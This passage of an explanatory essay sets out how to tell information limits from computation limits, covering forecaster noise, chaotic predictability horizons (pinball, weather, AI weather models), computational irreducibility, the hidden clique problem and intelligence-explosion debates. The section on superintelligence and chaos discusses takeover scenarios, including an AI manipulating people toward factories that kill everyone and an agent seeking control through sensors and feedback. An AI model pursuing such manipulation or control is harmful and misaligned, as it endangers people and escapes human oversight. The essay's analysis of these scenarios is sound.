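where Var measures how much a quantity varies and Cov measures how far two quantities vary together. The scale makes the variance of Z* equal to 1, so a forecaster with information of 1 and no bias or noise would know every outcome.

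The researchers applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial on probability and some to teams. Each year they also named the top 2% "superforecasters", who then worked together. The table compares forecasts made 30 days before the outcome by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). A lower score is better. The last three columns give the model's estimate of each part's contribution, as a percentage of the first group's score.

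| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributed the most in every row, even though the organisers had designed the training to reduce bias. The tutorial contained no news about the events in the questions, so its benefit is good evidence of a computation gap.

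Dividing the credit between information and noise reduction is difficult because the effect of each depends on the other. Consider a forecaster who has no information and so much noise that she says 0% or 100% at random. Her expected Brier score is 0.5. Full information alone leaves the score at 0.5 because the noise still determines her forecasts. Removing the noise alone lowers it to 0.25 because she then always says 50%. Doing both lowers it to 0. Noise reduction therefore lowers the score by 0.5 if it comes second and by 0.25 if it comes first. Satopää and colleagues average over the possible orders, which credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

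Bias and noise belong mostly to the computation gap, since an ideal reasoner would avoid both. Information is harder to place, because a forecaster can gain it by reading more reports or by understanding the same reports better, and the BIN model doesn't distinguish the two. The noise estimate may also include systematic errors that the model fails to describe. To test the model, the researchers asked people to predict the moves of simple programs playing a repeated game. They showed some people about twice as many rounds and altered some of the moves that others saw, either at random or always in the same direction. The model correctly identified the kind of change in each case.

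An easy way to add computation is to average several people's forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and extracted more information.

### How the test misleads

If more computation doesn't improve the results, the cause may be a poor method rather than a lack of information. A codebreaker who relies only on three-letter frequencies will usually fail on a solvable 40-letter message, even with a faster machine. A language model whose answers stop improving with longer reasoning may have the same problem.

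Measuring a theory against a weaker prediction method can make the theory seem more complete than it is. On the games where the theory was 68% complete, the theory's error rate was 0.49 and the lookup table's was 0.41. Bagged decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, had an error rate of 0.45. If Fudenberg and colleagues had used the trees instead of the lookup table as the ceiling, the theory would have seemed about 81% complete.

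A lookup table can also fail if it has too few cases to learn from. With a fifth of the coin data, its error was 0.2504, slightly worse than always answering 50%. An investigator who stopped there might have concluded that people's imitation flips were unpredictable. So it is worth trying a different kind of method as well as running the same one for longer, and testing each on artificial data that contain a known pattern.

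Similar scores among the best performers are weak evidence that no one can do better, because the performers may share a method. Two theories of how people imitate a coin had nearly equal errors, 0.2494 and 0.2492, but both assumed that people try to even out heads and tails. The lookup table showed that this tendency accounts for less than half of the predictable pattern. Equal scores from AI and human forecasters are also weak evidence of a limit, since these forecasters may share a method too.

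Errors in the evidence and the calculation can also partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the result worse and look like a mistake. Suppose an instrument reads 8 metres too shallow and the formula that converts its readings into depths adds 5 metres too many. The final depth is 3 metres too shallow. Correcting only the instrument makes it 5 metres too deep, and correcting only the formula makes it 8 metres too shallow. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they try to separate errors in their data from errors in their models.

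Forecasters who know that their reasoning is noisy can compensate by keeping their forecasts closer to the base rate, the usual frequency of such events. Their forecasts then look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information. If γ is the information and δ the noise, the apparent information is γ² / (γ + δ). In the comparison with superforecasters, untrained individuals had information of 0.32 and noise of 1.02. Had they corrected fully for the noise, their apparent information would have been about 0.08, and an investigator would have advised them to read more news when they needed to reason more consistently. The BIN model avoids this mistake by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own noise. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) offers some support for that assumption. In its experiments,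 people judging the average angle of several patterns allowed for noise in what they saw but overlooked the noise that their own reasoning added.

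## Estimating how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

For some physical systems, a forecaster can estimate in advance when more calculation will stop helping. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Even an ideal reasoner who knew the laws of motion exactly would have to start from measurements, which always contain some error. The predictability horizon is the time after which that error has grown so much that a forecast is no better than predicting the system's long-run average.

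### The horizon formula

Suppose the measured state differs from the true one by a small amount δ. After a time t the difference has grown to about δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to Δ, the forecast stays useful until a time T at which

δe^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula in *Predictability* and point out that T depends mainly on λ, because the logarithm changes slowly. If errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error adds two days to the forecast.

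When Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the predictability horizon. A decision that needs more accuracy has a smaller Δ, so its forecast is useful for less time. Estimating T takes four steps.

1. Estimate δ from the known accuracy of the instruments.
2. Run a model of the system twice, from starts that differ very slightly, and record how fast the runs separate. Repeat this from many starts. The average growth per unit of time in the logarithm of the separation is λ.
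3. Choose Δ by asking how large an error would change the decision.
4. Calculate T and compare it with how long past forecasts stayed useful, since the model's growth rate may be wrong.

Rounding in the calculation and faults in the model also add errors, and chaos amplifies those too. While these errors are larger than the measurement error, better calculation lengthens the forecast. Once they are much smaller, the forecast is information-limited.

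### Twelve bounces of pinball

Heninger (2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball machine in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces, so simple geometry determines its path.

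Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the disk at slightly different points, and the directions of those points from its centre differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths at least 2d/R apart in angle. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

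L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and N bounces multiply it by 5^N. With time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5. If the tolerable error is the radius of a disk, the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error in position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

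Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds about 1.4 bounces (ln 10 / ln 5) to the prediction. Measuring ten million times more accurately, from a millimetre down to the width of an atom, therefore adds only ten bounces.

Heninger argues that nobody can predict the ball's path far beyond 12 bounces. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, knowing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, so the path still becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. Using quantum mechanics from the start doesn't help, because the wave that describes the ball spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. After about 12 bounces, there is some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the table.

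### When small errors grow faster

The formula uses one growth rate for errors of every size, but in air and water the rate varies with size because small eddies change much faster than large ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* notes that the smallest and fastest motions set the Lyapunov exponent of the atmosphere as a whole. Putting that exponent into the formula would give a horizon far shorter than the several days for which forecasters can predict large weather systems. Errors about small eddies soon become as large as the eddies themselves and stop growing, and from then on the slower growth of larger errors matters more.

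A better estimate lets the growth rate depend on the size of the error, s, and adds up the time the error spends at each size:

T = ∫ ds / (s λ(s)), from s = δ to s = Δ.

If λ is constant, this is the original formula. For fully developed turbulence, *Predictability in the large* finds that λ(s) is proportional to 1/s², so halving an error makes it grow four times as fast. Writing λ(s) = c/s² gives

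T = (Δ² − δ²) / 2c.

However small δ becomes, T never exceeds Δ²/2c, so even perfect measurement of everything above some tiny scale leaves a finite horizon. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the horizon by less than the one before, whereas in pinball each would add the same 1.4 bounces if there were no quantum limit. Simplified simulations of turbulence confirm the 1/s² rule, but it would be very hard to observe in experimental data.

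The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had already argued that some fluids can be predicted only a finite time ahead. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey deterministic laws, yet no observer could distinguish them from fluids that don't. In his account, small-scale errors spread to larger scales, and errors double faster at smaller scales. *The real butterfly effect* (2020) illustrates this with a grid of weather measurements that supports a five-day forecast. Halving the grid spacing adds two and a half days, halving it again adds one and a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches ten days but never exceeds it. Three halvings would require 64 times as many weather stations and produce a forecast of about 9.4 days.

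Nobody has settled whether the real atmosphere behaves this way. Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that friction between molecules would damp a butterfly's disturbance long before it could cause a tornado. Palmer (2024), in a reply also called *Butterfly effects*, calls their model plausible but heuristic, and says nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. The errors that matter in practice may also be much larger than a butterfly's disturbance. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a turbulence model with detailed simulations of two winter storms, and concluded that regional forecasts may often be limited by errors in the large-scale weather.

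### Fitting the start to the weather that followed

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. At that rate, errors double almost three times in two weeks. When later researchers ran more detailed models from almost identical starting conditions, the errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

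Vonich and Hakim studied the limit by asking whether any starting state close to the measured one would have led to a good long forecast. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a given date and run it for two days.
2. Compare the result with what ERA5 shows for those two days.
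3. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and change them all slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat many times, then lengthen the run by three days and carry on.

They did this for 732 starts, two for every day of 2020. Adjusting the starting states reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. They also fitted a smaller set of 61 starts to 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until day 27.5, and at 15 days they were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at five. The changes to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in records of such states.

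This procedure can't be used to make forecasts, because adjusting the start for 1 January requires the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster is trying to predict. A forecaster could at most apply an average correction learned from other dates. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all their adjustments to every start, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all the benefit depended on knowing the later weather. Even that average came from the same year's weather.

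The result could still matter as evidence that good starting states exist, which better instruments or better analysis of existing observations might one day find. But the adjustments could also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which can't use all the adjusted quantities and needed them converted to a finer grid, but the difference still suggests that much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

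### Blaming the data or the model

The depth instrument and its conversion formula posed the same difficulty earlier, because an error in one partly cancelled an error in the other. In November, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate initial-condition error from model error for 36 forecast starts in 2017. This time they could adjust the starting state, GraphCast itself, or both. To adjust GraphCast, they added a small set of extra numbers to its weights.

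Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but such a flexible method can also fit chance features of one particular fortnight.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise it could change only GraphCast. The new starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, up from 14% without the check, and GraphCast's by 31%, so the gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64 percentage points to 10. Adding back the changes to GraphCast itself returned its improvement to 75%.

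The 21% is only a hint of how much of the error lay in the starting states, though it is the best one available. Both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its faults, so their agreement doesn't prove that a starting state is accurate. Without the matching starting state, the changes to GraphCast improved its forecasts by 7% on the first day but worsened them by 9% on the fifth, so they weren't a general fix. Vonich and Hakim now say that the November results make them less certain that their 30-day fits reveal a longer predictability limit in the atmosphere itself.

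### AI models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models also differ from physics-based models in how small errors grow, which bears on the prediction limit. In a physics-based model, a very small disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the smaller it is, the faster it grows at first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in AI models trained in the usual way, small errors grow no faster than large ones. The errors still grow exponentially, so these models are chaotic.

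The researchers attribute this to coarse training data. ERA5 leaves out most small-scale motion, and AI models usually learn to predict its data in steps of 6 to 24 hours. To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks of a single design on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Training on the full data produced rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

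The coarse networks did better with less detailed data because they had learned the average effect of the fast variables without simulating them, and so had no small errors to amplify. A forecaster who can't measure the small eddies accurately may do better by averaging over them than by simulating them from inaccurate starting values.

Pangu-Weather gave a similar result on real weather. It has four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed above the threshold for useful skill for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, but small errors in the 1-hour version grew more like those in a physics-based model. Coarse data may not fully explain these differences. The 1-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast, so its errors have more chances to build up, and it also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

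The team also trained a network to run backwards. It could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past, while the forward version could predict it 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing have erased details the calculation needs. The backward network's success suggests it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

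These findings also cover models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones as expected, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts. At scales of about 400 km, the initial spread among its forecasts was, by the study's measure, less than a tenth of what it should have been, and it stayed too small. The study covered only one starting date, so the size of the failure may differ in other weather.

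### What remains of the two-week limit

The two-week limit still describes current practice. No genuine forecast of day-to-day weather in these studies stayed useful beyond two weeks, and the AI models' own lead times were a little over nine days. The limit has less support as a law of nature, because Lorenz's argument depends on how errors spread between scales in the real atmosphere, and the estimates from physics-based models vary by a week or more.

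The 30-day fits don't settle the matter. GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to impose the limit, so we can't infer from its behaviour whether the atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted runs followed a record of real weather, not just another run of the same model. They take this as a sign that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. Their reply is weakened because the adjusted starting conditions didn't work as well in Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent small storms, so the claim covers only weather on the scale of large pressure systems and above.

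Two weeks is therefore a sensible planning figure for the weather on a particular day, though a forecaster should be ready to revise it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) distinguishes fast weather, whose predictability is limited for every model, from slowly changing conditions that let AI models keep some skill beyond 14 days in certain regions. Long-run averages stay predictable for longer still. In March, a farmer can't know whether it will rain on 10 June but can know how often it usually rains on that date.

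Forecasts inside the horizon were limited by both information and computation. Chen and colleagues note that AI models trained on historical records have outperformed leading physics-based models at lead times of up to ten days. The records already held usable patterns that the older methods had missed.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

If some predictions are impossible for everyone, there may be tasks that no intelligence can do well. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues this about a superintelligence, defined as a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Planning often requires prediction. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so how far ahead one can predict increases only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements, which are never perfect. The paper concludes that extra intelligence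 brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on predicting such a system.

AI Impacts argues that intelligence would still be useful in dealing with chaos, because a superintelligence could predict the statistics of many chaotic systems and might find patterns that people have missed. It also argues that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example of the sort of plan the argument rules out: an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which leads through a long chain of events to factories that can kill everyone. At some point in the chain, chaos would make the next step impossible to foresee.

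Critics mostly accept Heninger's mathematics but reject his claim that without predicting what will happen, nobody can plan a strategy that performs consistently well. His own example, pinball, counts against this claim, as he partly acknowledges. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

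A capable agent can likewise choose plans that don't need the forecast. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the same forum, one participant suggests asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos doesn't make such a plan worse, because a forecast has no value if it wouldn't change the decision.

Where the agent can't avoid the chaotic part, it can make repeated corrections. Suppose a pinball player could see the ball's position to within a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next disk, and the player would then reduce it to 1 millimetre again, so the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. Without the nudges, the same player would lose track of the ball after about two bounces, and a player with atomic precision would lose track after 12. An agent that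 can act on the system needs to measure and correct it more often than once every T in the formula, with pushes strong enough to cancel the accumulated error. It doesn't need to predict any further ahead than that. The longest reply to Heninger's essay on LessWrong gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems contain a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

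An agent may also be able to make the system less chaotic. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but vibrating its pivot fast enough keeps it upright without any forecasting. Similarly, a player willing to cheat could open the pinball machine and change its settings to get a high score.

Feedback also has limits. A participant in the second discussion points out that a chaotic system stops following the agent's plan once the agent loses contact with it. Another agent with faster feedback can also cancel a small push before it grows, or base its choices on random numbers that nobody else can predict. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

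Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent can keep observing the system and acting on it. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that relies on one small action and a long chain of unobserved consequences, but a much weaker one to an agent that can watch the results and act again. Such an agent needs sensors and a means of acting, which is one reason it might want control. The argument from chaos is also little help in comparing an AI with people, who face the same prediction horizons. AI Impacts itself doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

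## Recognising problems where the calculation is too costly

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail when the forecaster can't measure the starting state accurately enough. Other problems stay unsolved even when the decider has every relevant fact, because working out the answer would take longer than anyone can wait. The whole shortfall in these problems is a computation gap, but a faster computer may hardly narrow it. The 200-letter cipher would be such a problem if trying every key were the only way to solve it.

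### How the cost grows

Computer scientists usually call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n. A problem is intractable if it has no fast method. People also use the word more loosely for problems with no known fast method.

Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem with n items, and another takes 2^n. On a computer a thousand times faster, the n² method can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time. The 2^n method can handle only about ten more items, for example 60 instead of 50.

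Someone who doesn't know how a method's running time grows can time it on small cases. If doubling the size always multiplies the time by about the same number (four, for n²), the method is probably polynomial. If each added item doubles the time, no realistic amount of computing time will be enough for much larger cases. This tests only the method, and a faster one may exist for the same problem.

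### Processes without a shortcut

Some calculations are long because they follow a process that takes many steps. Elementary cellular automata are the standard examples. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A pattern that starts from a single 1 can spread by one cell in each direction at every step, so running n steps takes about n² updates.

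Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Many steps of this rule can be computed at once. If n is a power of two, a cell will be 1 after n steps if exactly one of the two cells n places to its left and right is 1 now. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so the row after a million steps can be computed in seven such jumps.

Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for this rule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that for most complex systems, the only way to learn the state after n steps is to run all n. He called this property computational irreducibility.

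Taken literally, Wolfram's definition is too strict, because a program could avoid the real rows without saving any work: it could compute a slightly altered version of every row and convert only the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a more robust version. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that can compute the nth row, for every n, must produce along the way data from which each earlier row can be recovered in a vanishing share of the average time per step in the most efficient step-by-step simulation.

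From this they proved that no program can be more than a constant factor faster than that simulation. Adding the quick conversions to any program for an irreducible automaton turns it into a step-by-step simulation that takes hardly any longer, so the original program can't be much faster than the best simulation.

Proving that a particular process is irreducible is harder. Zwirn and Delahaye left this open for all their candidates, which included rule 30, rule 110 and the powers of two written in decimal. The powers of two look like a weak candidate, because six squarings get from 2 to 2^64. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, makes the same point about powers of three. He also cites an experiment in which Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game with simple rules in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. A process may therefore seem to have no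 shortcut only because of how it is described.

### Predicting only the coarse features

A decider may not need to predict every cell of an automaton. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that would predict only the large-scale behaviour of each automaton. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single coarse value. The method works if blocks with the same coarse values always lead to the same coarse results. The coarse row then follows its own rule and can be predicted without simulating the individual cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

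Rule 146, whose patterns look random, shows what this gains and loses. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous step. Solid runs of 1s can therefore only shrink. A run of 300 loses one cell at each end at every step, so a single division is enough to predict that it will disappear after 150 steps.

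The coarse rule leaves out everything narrower than three cells, which includes nearly all of the random-looking pattern. In a random starting row, one block in eight is solid. After one coarse step, only one in 512 is, because a solid block then requires nine 1s in a row at the start. From then on, the forecast for almost every block is 0, which is correct but gives the forecaster very little information. The coarse rule lets someone skip the simulation if their payoff depends on long solid runs, but it offers almost nothing to someone betting on a single cell. Weather models trained on coarse data were similarly good at forecasting large pressure systems and poor at forecasting small disturbances.

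The evidence that truly irreducible systems have useful coarse forecasts is thinner than the figure of 240 suggests. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard rule 110 as the only elementary automaton proved irreducible, because it can imitate any computer. Zwirn and Delahaye, who use a stricter definition, still count it as an open case. The coarse version of rule 110 is trivial. It tracks the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so it forecasts only that the pattern won't appear after the start. Rule 30 was among the 16 automata for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version, and they didn't know whether a larger search would have found one.

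### The hidden clique

In the hidden clique problem, the evidence is enough to identify the answer, but no known fast method can find it. Someone builds a network of a million nodes, tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. They then secretly choose some of the nodes and link every pair among them, forming a clique. The task is to find those nodes from the finished network.

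The evidence is sufficient once the planted clique is larger than any that the coin tosses produce by accident. The expected number of accidental cliques with k nodes is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from n. With a million nodes, this comes to about 130 for cliques of 33 nodes, 0.0004 for 34 and 2 × 10^−43 for 40. A planted clique of somewhat more than 40 nodes is therefore almost certainly the only one of its size, just as a long ciphertext almost certainly has only one sensible reading.

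An ideal reasoner could check every set of 40 nodes, but there are about 10^192 of them. A better search would check sets of 20, because only about one outside node will happen to be linked to all 20 members. That still leaves about 4 × 10^101 sets.

Known fast methods work only when the clique has at least roughly √n nodes, about 1,000 here, probably because nodes in smaller cliques have too few extra links to stand out. An ordinary node has about 500,000 links, with a typical variation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 more, which is enough to detect the thousand nodes with methods that analyse the whole network at once. Belonging to a clique of 40 adds only about 20, far less than the typical variation.

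As of September 2026, researchers knew of no fast method for finding cliques much smaller than √n, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). Part of the evidence that none exists comes from studies showing that restricted families of algorithms, including some of the most powerful general techniques, fail to find such cliques. This is good evidence but not proof, because a new algorithm might belong to none of those families. The question matters beyond networks because researchers have shown that several other problems of finding faint patterns in noisy data are hard if this one is.

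### What a limited observer can learn

In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Suppose X is a random dataset and T is a limit on running time. Each program P that works within the limit gives a probability P(X) to any dataset it might see. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

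(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The measure then splits the total in two:

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = the length of P*
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to them. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A repeating pattern has little of either.

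A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. It expands a short random seed of k bits into a sequence of n bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. An ideal reasoner has only k bits of uncertainty about the sequence, but Finzi and colleagues proved that for a polynomial-time observer the entropy is close to n bits, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant.

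The generator doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, even though it is a fixed calculation that appears to create n − k bits of information. The inequality applies to what an ideal reasoner could extract, and the extra bits exist only for an observer who can't work backwards from the sequence to the seed. For such an observer, calculation can create learnable structure as well as apparent randomness.

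To show the difference, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, given a random starting row. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, and it had little epiplexity or entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, which had very high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, so its epiplexity was high.

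The result for rule 30 reflects the limits of those models more than the difficulty of the task. Running the rule takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a laptop can do instantly, and a program that did so would leave no entropy. In another test with only 8 steps, a model learned to predict the later row from the earlier one perfectly, but it did worse than an ideal reasoner at working backwards. An epiplexity estimate therefore depends on the kind of program doing the learning as well as on the time limit.

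A decider also can't use the measure to find out whether information or computation is the limit, because an observer with limited computation can't distinguish secure pseudorandom data from real coin tosses.

### Looking instead of calculating

When a calculation is too long to carry out, people can sometimes measure the result instead. The equations of airflow determine the lift on a wing, but solving them in full detail for a whole aircraft takes too much computing, so engineers put a model in a wind tunnel and measure the forces. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but for decades laboratories had to measure the shape with X-rays because nobody could reliably calculate it.

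An ideal reasoner would have no use for these measurements, since it could work out the results itself. For a real decider, they can be as valuable as the calculation it can't carry out. If an informant names 20 members of a 40-node hidden clique, the decider can list every node linked to all 20, which will give the other 20 members and perhaps one non-member. Even ten names would reduce the task to finding a 30-node clique among about 1,000 nodes, and 30 is close to √1,000, the size at which fast methods start to work.

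The essayist Gwern gives two examples from robotics in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A self-driving car may be worse than a person at interpreting what it sees, but it can carry a laser sensor that measures distances directly. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can read barcodes on the floor.

A good algorithm can settle many cases, but an observation usually settles only one, so a new wing needs a new test. Enough observations can, however, reduce the computation needed later. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured and could then predict many that they hadn't. Observation doesn't help forecast an irreducible process unless someone can run a faster copy of it, because the outcome can't be observed until the process reaches it.

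### Does complexity make extra computing nearly worthless?

If most important problems resembled the 2^n example, a thousandfold increase in computing power would achieve very little. Some writers have used this to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating rate.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made an empirical version of the case in a January 2018 blog post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Chess programs had gained rating points at a roughly constant rate for over 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like chess, each improvement in a machine's intelligence would add less than the last to its ability to design the next machine. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its level after time T is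 roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" but accepted that nobody could be sure.

In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he added that chess ratings would soon stop rising. By one estimate, the program AlphaZero would already score 36% against a perfect player. That puts it about 100 rating points below perfect play, or two years of progress at the usual 50 points a year.

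Whether the gains in chess were small depends on the measure. Princeton CITP acknowledged an objection from some of Felten's readers that a steady rise in rating is really an exponential rise in quality. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Gaining 50 points a year for thirty years would multiply them by more than 5,000. A decision-maker should care about the payoff, which may follow the rating, the odds or neither.

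Gwern's essay replies to a related argument by the writer Ramez Naam. If designing a mind is an n² problem, a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Naam calculated that, in that case, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could produce a successor only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself and use more computers.

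Gwern disputes nearly every premise of the complexity argument. For the argument to hold, important problems must be hard in the cases that actually arise, must require exact answers, and must reward a slightly better solver only slightly. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. A small advantage can also bring a large reward if it decides a contest. Based on 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

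Gwern's examples defeat the general argument, because a problem's complexity class alone doesn't determine the value of more computing. They don't refute Felten's narrower claim, which rests on the record of chess programs and needs no assumption about worst cases. Neither writer measured how the ability to design machines responds to intelligence or computing power. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar complaint about the case for explosive growth, which he argues relies on growth assumptions without enough support.

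### Better algorithms and proven floors

One escape route on Gwern's list is that experts may be wrong about how hard a problem is. In the autumn of 2026, AI-generated proofs settled several questions of this kind. Some showed that problems could be solved with less computation, while others proved a minimum amount of computation or level of difficulty that no method can get below.

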